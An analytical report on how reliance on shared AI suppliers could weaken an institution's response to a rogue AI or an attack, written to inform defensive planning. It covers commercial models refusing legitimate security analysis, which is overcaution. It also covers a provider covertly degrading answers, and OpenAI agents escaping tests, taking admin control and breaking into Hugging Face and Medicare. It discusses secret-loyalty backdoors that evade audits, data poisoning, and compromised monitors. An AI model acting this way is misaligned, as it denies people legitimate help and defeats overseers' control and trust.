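P is the chance that all n of an institution's providers fail together, p is the chance that a given provider fails, and b is the share of failures that affect every provider. The first part of the formula, bp, is the chance of a shared failure. Each provider also has a (1 − b)p chance of failing separately, and raising that to the power n gives the chance that they all do so at once.

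Suppose each of three providers has a 5% chance of being down when an office needs it. If their failures are independent (b = 0), the chance that all three are down is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If one failure in five is shared (b = 0.2), the chance is (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.8 × 0.05)³ = 0.010064, or roughly one in 100, which is about 80 times higher.

Almost all of that risk comes from the shared part, so a fourth provider would lower it only from 0.01006 to 0.01000, while halving b would lower it to about 0.0051. The office would therefore do better to move one assistant to a different host than to buy another on the same host. Three partly separate providers are still much better than one, because an office with a single provider would have a 5% chance of being left with no working assistant, about five times as high.

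### Outages that hit several providers

Competing AI companies rent computers from each other. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announces that the company will use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also has large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse* reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use Google's cloud. Google may therefore run parts of ChatGPT and Claude as well as Gemini.

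Claude runs on several hosts, so it can lose one and keep running, perhaps more slowly. But if officials cut power to SpaceX's data centres to stop a rogue system there, they might also slow down Claude for the people helping with the response.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude and Grok began failing at about 9:30 New York time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong compared the companies' incident records and calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes (*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, 2026). Some Gemini users also reported trouble, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

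The overlap may have been shorter than 93 minutes. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed a routing error at about 11:17 and later had more errors, so ChatGPT may have worked normally in between. The faults affected only some ChatGPT users.

The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Claude's problems began around the same time and that Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem. If Anthropic really uses all of Colossus 1, Grok must run on other machines, so a shared fault would have to be in something like the power supply or network.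 ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and no public evidence connects its routing error to Memphis.

In 2025 a failure in Google Cloud's identity service, which checks who may use a system, took both the coding service Replit and the AI software firm LlamaIndex offline, according to VentureBeat. A customer of both would have lost access to both, whichever AI models the two companies used, because both relied on Google's cloud.

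Other outages stay within one company. OpenAI traced one in April 2026 to the part of its own system that authorises ChatGPT requests. A brief disruption overloaded it, and automatic retries made the overload worse. Rivals had no reason to fail at the same time, but a similar overload could spread an outage from one provider to another. If Claude failed and thousands of customers' programs switched to ChatGPT within seconds, ChatGPT might not have enough capacity for them.

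These cases allow a very rough estimate of b for outages. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), by IsDown, which monitors online services, counted about 89 hours of incidents at Anthropic that month and 45 at OpenAI. That is roughly 12% and 6% of the time, but most incidents were minor, so the chance of a complete outage must be much lower. Five of Anthropic's incidents were major, a rate of 60 a year. If only the 3 September outage also affected both rivals, b would be just under 2%.

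In the illustrative example, if b is 2%, the chance of losing all three providers is about 0.0011. That is nine times the chance under full independence, but far lower than when b is 20%. The estimate applies to ordinary months. An attack on power or communications could hit several providers at once, which would make b much higher when the providers were most needed for a response.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

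Models that keep running can still fail together by giving the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

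Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes, but so were accurate models from different companies. The accurate models a government wants to buy may therefore be the ones that fail on the same questions. Part of the effect could come from the questions, since the few that accurate models get wrong may have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models. To correct for tempting wrong answers, they compared the mistakes each pair of models shared with how often the other models made the same ones. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by checking how far a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers to open-ended questions when it processed them together.

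Pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.09, so choosing dissimilar models might remove about half of the agreement beyond chance. However, the link between similar writing and agreement was fairly weak, and it was clear in only four of the ten tests taken separately.

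Their measure before that correction is also the closest of these to b. It is the share of cases where two models give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one is wrong. For four example pairs tested on difficult science questions, it ranged from about 2% to 47%. A b of 0.2 is well within that range, but exam questions are a poor substitute for server logs or cabinet briefings.

The reason these mistakes coincide is less certain. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception can end up in all of them. A model can also pick up errors through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the answers of another company's model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models.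 Shared training material or a common base model could explain such a close match.

### Rivals as a check on one another

Despite these overlaps, the variety of suppliers may be one of the better features of the AI market. Competing suppliers have a strong reason to expose each other's faults. An analyst who doubts ChatGPT's account of an attack can check it with Gemini, and a company that distrusts its provider can switch to another.

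Consulting several AI models protects better against an outage than against a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually gave the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted a model that was right.

Using one model to grade another's work has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake itself. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. A model's confidence may not be much help in spotting shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude tended to be confident about the mistakes they shared, though it compared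 the two models on only 46 questions.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Officials who get three different explanations of an attack from three models at least know they have to check the evidence. If all three models agree, officials still need another source before acting on something as serious as an accusation against China.

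Governments also have more choice among AI models than they do for much of their other software. GenAI.mil offers three assistants, while few offices keep a second operating system or email service ready for all their staff. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Windows computers around the world in July 2024, offices that used only Windows had nothing to switch to. Among its customers, the log-in software company Okta found that Microsoft 365 had more than ten times as many monthly active users as Anthropic, the most widely used of the newer AI companies.

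But staff reach ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through the same computers and office networks, and usually with the same log-in. If a faulty software update like CrowdStrike's disabled those computers, the office would lose all three assistants at once, even if the companies that make them shared no suppliers.

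## How a shared supplier or model could weaken a response

If an institution depends on an AI assistant, and the supplier or the model becomes part of the threat, the response could suffer in five ways. The service could stop, or the model could refuse the work. An adversary could read the responders' plans. The assistant could give slanted advice. Agents could use their permissions against the people they work for. Leaders could delay disconnecting a dangerous system because too much else relies on it.

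How a response could be weakened depends on who is trying to weaken it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers tampering by nation-states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents, which are agents that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. A provider's leadership belongs on the list too, because it can change a model without breaking in. The table's entries are inferences about what each of these actors could do.

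| What goes wrong | Functions most at risk | Misaligned model | Provider's leadership or insider | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service stops or model refuses | Detecting, attributing | Declines tasks or does them badly | Closes accounts or tightens filters | Disables the provider or its host |
| Plans leak | Deciding, acting | Needs a way to pass them on | Reads stored requests | Steals stored requests |
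| Advice is slanted | Attributing, deciding | Slants its own answers | Trains or instructs the model to do it | Tampers with training data |
| Agents act against users | Detecting, acting | Misuses its permissions | Gives hidden instructions | Hijacks the agent |
| Switching off costs too much | Deciding | Gains time | Can raise the cost in advance | Gains time |

A short delay in the response could be enough for people trying to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. If a defence ministry's AI assistants failed or misled it for a single day, that might be enough to keep those forces from intervening.

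### When the service stops or the model refuses

Losing a model harms a response if the team needs it within hours, somebody else controls access and no replacement is ready. A withdrawal and a refusal happened in the summer of 2026, and the provider was not trying to obstruct anyone in either case.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Presumably it couldn't sort its customers by nationality at such short notice.

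Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that had tested its work on an older Claude could have switched the same evening. But a second model from the same company would not help if the company withdrew or the government banned all its products.

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by AI agents and wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

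According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and Claude was among the tools that refused to help. Open Source For You (2026) also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the tools that refused. If that is right, one company supplied both the attacking models and a tool that wouldn't help investigate them. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since this kind of filter would block the same commands no matter who wrote them. But a hostile provider could get the same result by tightening its filters and calling the change a safety measure.

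Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that a provider might also flag a defender's account during an incident. He has a business interest in promoting open models, but he is right that a suspended account could cut a team off from its other AI tools.

After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. This should prevent many mistaken refusals, but OpenAI still decides who is in the programme. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advises teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one, and warns that "an exception process is not a fallback". Running a model on its own machines protects a team from a provider's filters refusing its requests and from the provider withdrawing access. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because running models is its business. A small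 water company would probably need to share a machine with others or pay a security firm to keep a model ready.

### Who could read the plans

Suppose officials use an online assistant to plan a raid on a data centre where a rogue system is running. Their questions pass through machines that the provider or its cloud host operates. If someone hostile at either company reads them, the system's owner could learn of the raid and move copies elsewhere first. An AI company under investigation could learn in the same way what evidence officials had.

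This works only if the records exist in readable form and the culprit can reach them. According to Shopifreaks' *Here’s why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 came with mandatory 30-day data retention. Such records help a provider spot misuse, but an insider or a thief could also use them to see a month of a customer's work.

This evidence is about what providers can see. It doesn't show that any provider has used a customer's files to obstruct an investigation. Promises not to train on customers' data, such as OpenAI's to the Pentagon, don't determine who may read that data.

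Passing on information about a response plan is harder for a misaligned model than for its provider's staff. The copy that helps write the plan has access to it, but copies running elsewhere do not. To warn them, the first copy would need a channel such as a shared file store or messaging tool. An office assistant that can search documents but not send anything has few opportunities to do this.

The best safeguard is to keep plans against a provider off that provider's systems. Hugging Face got this protection almost by accident because it ran GLM-5.2 itself, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its machines. A contract that limits data retention also helps against thieves and curious employees, but hostile leaders at the provider could break it.

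### Slanted advice and hidden loyalties

An AI assistant can harm an investigation without saying anything false. It could place an incriminating log entry on page 40 of a report, leave one option out of a briefing, or describe the evidence against its maker as thin. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of intelligence analysts whose AI system consistently underestimates an adversary. Such a slant can change a decision only if it concerns something important and its readers have no other source that would expose it.

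The most deliberate version is a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines this as someone intentionally causing a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it to the people who use or audit the model. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. A narrow loyalty might lead to one fixed action only in response to one signal, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods.

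A model can favour somebody even if nobody planned it. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. His company, xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The episode is weak evidence of a plot, but it shows that a deployed model can give its maker's owner special weight without users being told.

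Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty that had been deliberately trained into a model. They trained small open-weight models to encourage extreme action that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models encouraged such action in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition. In similar conversations that didn't, the three main models did so at most once in 40. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

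Outside auditors could question the models and try to draw out hidden behaviour, but couldn't look inside them. Their fixed tests never detected the loyalty when they didn't know which politician it favoured, even if they knew what activated it. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell these models from normal ones either.

Once auditors knew whom a model was loyal to, asking directly exposed the loyalty at least once in 30 attempts for six of seven models, though the success rate was at most 17%. This is somewhat encouraging for a government that suspects an AI company's leaders, because it already knows whose interests to test for. Detecting loyalty to an unknown attacker would be harder.

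Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model found planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. But customers can't normally see a commercial model's training data. If the provider planted the loyalty, it also controls the best evidence, and an outside inspector would need a legal right to see it.

These were small models with a narrow loyalty, so the results don't establish that anyone could hide a broad loyalty in a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an outside party across many situations. They think simple hidden triggers are already feasible, and cite Anthropic research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive with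 exclusive access to more capable AI could use it to build in loyalties that nobody else can detect.

Providers can also weaken answers, openly or quietly, without any secret loyalty. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would deliberately give less useful answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

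Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though deep in a 319-page document, and reversed it within about a day. Still, the case is good evidence that a provider can selectively weaken answers on one subject, in this case AI development. Investigators of a rogue model would need help with that subject, so a policy that affects only a small share of traffic could still affect their questions.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy from several vendors and to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test. A second vendor's model could reveal what the first left out, unless both make the same mistake. The simplest check is for an analyst to read a sample of the original records before seeing any summary, so that the analyst knows what those records contain even if the summary omits it.

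### How far an assistant could move a decision

Slanted advice is more dangerous if it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four persuasion experiments with 6,923 participants, run at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI systems in the study included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are also the main assistants in US government offices.

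AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, despite paid preparation and cash prizes. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them helped only slightly. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could supply. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when restricted. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

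In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21.

These results are a warning about what a provider could choose to do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to them. That could matter in a dispute over whether to shut down one of the suppliers.

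But the researchers had told the models to persuade, which isn't normally an AI office assistant's task. The participants were members of the public who had volunteered to chat with a stranger, whereas a minister has advisers, rivals and a legal department. The AI's advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

When researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about slow changes in public opinion, but very little about a crisis, where a cabinet might make an irreversible decision the same evening.

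The speed result suggests a simple safeguard for decisions. Officials could limit AI-written advice to a page, require a source for each claim, and have someone check those sources before the meeting. This would sacrifice some of the assistant's speed, but it would also remove much of what made the AI in the study persuasive.

### Agents with permission to act

An agent can do harm without persuading anybody. If it manages a network, it might delete the records of an intrusion, leave a compromised machine connected or send engineers to the wrong site. This would weaken detection and action most. It can happen only if the agent has the necessary permissions, the agent does something its users don't want, and nobody notices or reverses its actions in time.

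The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best public evidence here that a leading developer's agents can ignore limits and take serious unauthorised action outside a laboratory exercise. The victim was another company, though, not a user who had given the agents access, so the case doesn't show agents sabotaging an office that relies on them.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a larger danger in a fictional scenario where Chinese intelligence tampers with the training of a coding agent that millions of programmers use. The agent works normally for most of them but adds subtle weaknesses to American software. Researchers discover this nine months later, and organisations have to rewrite years of code because they can't tell which parts are safe.

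This scenario changes the removal test for software. Finished programs keep running without the coding agent that wrote them, but if the agent was compromised, disconnecting it doesn't remove the flaws it already introduced. A telecoms operator, for example, could find that the tools it uses to isolate part of its network are unreliable.

The scenario also assumes that the planted flaws look like ordinary mistakes, that security researchers miss them for months, and that one agent writes a very large share of the code. Companies can reduce the risk by having a different provider's model and a human engineer review changes to critical systems. They can also keep the version of those systems they used before adopting the agent.

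The main safeguard for agents already at work is what researchers call AI control, which assumes that a model might be compromised and uses monitoring to catch and block harmful actions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that the monitor can be compromised too. It should therefore come from a different source than the model it monitors. An agent that only needs to read logs should have no permission to delete them.

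Human approval before irreversible steps helps if the approval is real. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that reviewers need adequate information, skill and time, and the power to refuse. A reviewer who approves 300 network changes an hour has twelve seconds for each, which isn't enough to catch a well-disguised mistake.

### When switching off costs too much

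If a government disconnected a shared supplier during an emergency, several agencies and companies would lose their tools at once, which is the common-cause failure the government fears. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Let S be the cost of switching the supplier off, H the harm that this would prevent if the threat is real, and p the chance that it is real. Switching off is worthwhile when

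p > S / H

Suppose the threat would do $20 billion of damage. If disconnecting the supplier costs $2 billion, leaders should disconnect it once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If dependence has raised the cost to $10 billion, they need to be more than 50% sure. Tested fallbacks that cut the cost to $500 million would lower the threshold to 2.5%. Because evidence usually arrives over hours or days, a higher threshold means a later decision.

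Real leaders might wait longer than the formula suggests, because everybody would see the disruption a shutdown caused, while the disaster it prevented would remain hypothetical. The provider could add to the pressure by stressing how many hospitals or banks use its product. The formula also assumes that a shutdown would work. If copies of a rogue system are already running elsewhere, a shutdown prevents less harm and is harder to justify.

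Low introductory prices and convenient features are enough to raise S, even if the provider is not hostile before the crisis. Leaders of a provider who planned to seize power would have a reason to raise S deliberately, perhaps by discouraging customers from keeping a second supplier.

There is little evidence that leaders have delayed for this reason. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, players representing cabinet members worried about the economic and political harm of acting against a company their state had funded. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's newest models, but Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days. Few customers could have come to depend on it, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would treat a supplier that institutions have used for years.

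A tested fallback is the main safeguard because it directly reduces the disruption of disconnecting an AI assistant. Being able to disconnect in stages also helps. Officials could first remove the assistant's power to act, then stop sending it sensitive questions, and only later stop using it for routine drafting. If they agreed in advance on the evidence needed for each stage, they would have less to argue about in the crisis.

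### Disempowerment without a takeover

Dependence could also weaken people's control even if no model or executive is scheming against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but not automatically. People steer these systems through explicit choices such as voting and buying, and also have influence because the systems need human work. A state can't entirely ignore the people it needs as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

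Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. They compare a government in this position to one that lives on oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. AI may also be more effective than people at pursuing harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as profit at the public's expense. The harm then spreads to politics, as companies use their economic power to influence it and win rules that give them more of that power. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which could even threaten their survival.

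Two parts of the argument apply directly to an AI emergency. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government or a group of plotters can do, but machines that replace them might not refuse. Politicians may also come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and checking that advice could require still more AI. A cabinet might keep its formal power to order a shutdown but have nobody left who could explain what to shut down.

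The loss of skill can start before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in training for tasks they think AI will soon take over. An agency that stops hiring junior analysts because it expects better models next year may have no experienced analysts five years later, even if the models turn out worse than it expected.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that gradual dependence could disempower people, but they set a stricter test for calling the result permanent. People must first lose meaningful influence and then every realistic means of getting it back, so delegating work to AI isn't enough. An institution can still reverse the arrangement as long as it has skilled staff, other tools and the authority to change course. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, so institutions can use it to learn what to look for but not to measure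 how close they are to permanent disempowerment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A serious accident, a ban or a long technical slowdown might break that pattern and prompt institutions to rebuild their own skills. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that competition pushes companies and states to resume AI development.

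The early steps of the argument are more convincing than its conclusion. Staff cuts and lost routines can plausibly weaken an emergency response within a few years, but extinction would require a long series of further failures. Evidence from offices and companies suggests that changes there have so far been shallow.

Institutions can interrupt the process by keeping people in particular jobs even when AI is cheaper. This is expensive for a company whose competitors have automated. It should be easier for a national emergency team, which has no competitors. A country may need only a few thousand people in these jobs.

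### Which paths survive the objections

One reason to doubt these dangers is that an isolated copy of the model can't report back. The kind of isolation the Pentagon uses for classified work blocks most leaks and sudden withdrawals, unless someone with physical access helps.

Running a model on an isolated military network doesn't prevent slanted advice or refusals that are built into the model. An AI agent could still misuse its permissions to damage systems on that network. Switching the model off may also be more disruptive there, because replacements are slow to install. Most civilian offices and companies use online services and don't have the protection of an isolated network.

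If an agency runs its own fixed copy of a model and controls the updates, a provider that later turns hostile can't slant the model's answers. Customers who use a model online have less protection. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 about changes Anthropic had quietly made to its coding tool, which they said had made it worse.

However, freezing a version doesn't remove what was already in it. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved normally until a particular kind of conversation came up, so a frozen copy of such a model could pass its acceptance tests and change its behaviour later. A provider's leadership or an attacker would have to plan this well before the crisis, so freezing prevents improvised slanting, but not a loyalty prepared in advance or an unnoticed flaw. It also doesn't address stored requests or the disruption caused by switching off.

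The third doubt is whether separate copies would act together. A copy in the Treasury has no obvious way to agree a plan with one in the army. This is a good objection to stories in which every assistant rebels at once, and the lack of contact also makes it much harder for a misaligned model to pass secrets between offices. Agents can divide up work when software connects them, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, but copies in different ministries usually have no such connection.

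Identical copies of a model have the same tendencies, so they may give ten agencies advice that plays down the same evidence without coordinating. Refusals don't require coordination either, because one company's filter can block the same log for every customer who submits it. Human culprits also have less need for the copies to cooperate, since a provider's leadership can instruct all of them from one place.

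Most of the work assistants do is routine. Slanting a job description would give a model little advantage, and an office can usually wait a few days for a memo. Slanted advice and lost service are therefore much less dangerous outside the few teams that investigate attacks or brief leaders.

Even routine work can reveal sensitive plans, though, since travel bookings and staff rotas could show that a raid is coming. Routine maintenance can also require wide permissions, so an agent that installs updates may be able to do more damage than one that drafts speeches. Switching off AI systems would be disruptive largely because of the routine work they do. A minister could easily give up an AI speechwriter but would hesitate to disconnect a system that processes a million benefit claims.

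## How institutions learned of AI intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face's staff caught them within about two days. OpenAI's agents had also gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government didn't find out until 84 days later. The two cases test how well an institution can detect an AI intrusion and identify who is behind it without help from the AI company responsible.

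### How Hugging Face found the intruder

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and its security team cut off their network access on the Monday.

| Date | Days after 11 July | What became known | Who supplied the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 2 | An intruder was inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 | Users and the public learned of an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | Hugging Face |
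| 19 July | 8 | Agents were misusing OpenAI's own network | OpenAI |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Both companies, by comparing evidence |
| 21 July | 10 | The public learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI |

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later technical report, reports that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

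Conventional security software had also detected signs of the attack, so Hugging Face would probably have found the intruder without a language model, though perhaps later. Even a few hours mattered, because the agents carried out 44% of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions on the Saturday.

The investigators had more trouble with the AI tools they used afterwards. The commercial models that refused to analyse the attack were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze, which reports no refusal by an OpenAI model. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol also refused therefore has less support.

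GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used instead, saved time and helped decode the traffic that the agents had scrambled. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the passwords and keys the agents had taken, and GLM-5.2 helped find the rest. This was urgent because Hugging Face couldn't be sure it had locked the agents out until it knew which keys they held.

Hugging Face apparently noticed the large, noisy attack in July but may have missed a smaller, quieter intrusion in May. On 26 May, a few of OpenAI's agents found login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used those users' accounts to set up a data repository and a small web application on the site. Hugging Face's July disclosure doesn't mention this, and OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July attack.

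### How the two companies traced the attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Only a few OpenAI staff used that model, so outsiders had no copy to compare with the attacker.

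OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in the company's own network. Its staff then found Hugging Face login keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

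Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. It had learned much about the attack without OpenAI's records. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on a third party's machine.

But the name of an OpenAI server could also have meant that criminals had broken into OpenAI and were attacking from there. The victim could identify OpenAI as a suspect by itself, but it needed OpenAI to share its test records to rule out outside attackers and explain what the agents had been trying to do.

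The companies also had some luck. The 19 July alert came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not been active in OpenAI's network after 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert, and Hugging Face would have had to follow up on the server name and persuade OpenAI to search its records.

Comparing evidence directly with a hostile provider would be riskier. OpenAI used Hugging Face's description of its findings to help solve the case, but a company that wanted to hide its role could have used it to learn how much Hugging Face knew and decide which records to delete. Police or a national cyber agency could compare two companies' evidence without showing either company the other's. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging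 Face systems, companies say*, but the published accounts credit the two companies with making the connection.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Players in RAND's exercise struggled to tell whether China or a rogue agent was responsible. Their scenario lacked a clue that was available in the Hugging Face case, where the agents took five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of hacking problems used to test AI models. A spy or extortionist would probably have wanted customers' data, so the theft suggested that a test had gone wrong, but it didn't show whose test it was.

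Attribution came four days after disclosure. The delay did Hugging Face little further harm because it had already shut the agents out, but four days would be a very long time if attacks were continuing and a government was considering retaliation.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI could have prevented the attack with information it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates:

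- In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, security software raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents had improvised a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
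- On 5 July, six days before, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July problem did not understand the importance of the message board, even though other staff had identified it eight days earlier. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when several tools produced warnings that nobody connected. At both companies, the main failure in detection came between the first alert and the decision to act on it.

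OpenAI now wants to monitor its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably a best case, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the same incident. An alert alone would not have been enough either, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

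OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the software. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas previously staff needed a reason to stop a test. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

### The Medicare portal and the Gemini tests

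In the Australian case, nearly all of the delay came before the government learned of the intrusion. OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government learned on 10 September. The ranges in this table allow for OpenAI having learned on any date in August.

| Time since the first access | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
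| Somebody detects the intrusion | 2 days (Hugging Face) | 44 to 74 days (OpenAI) |
| Somebody traces it to OpenAI | 9 days (both companies) | 44 to 74 days (OpenAI) |
| The victim learns who was responsible | 9 days | 84 days |

OpenAI knew about the Medicare access 10 to 40 days before the government did. It may reasonably have spent some of that time checking what had happened, but the government couldn't look for damage or warn the people whose records might be at risk until it knew of the intrusion. In July, by contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day it found it.

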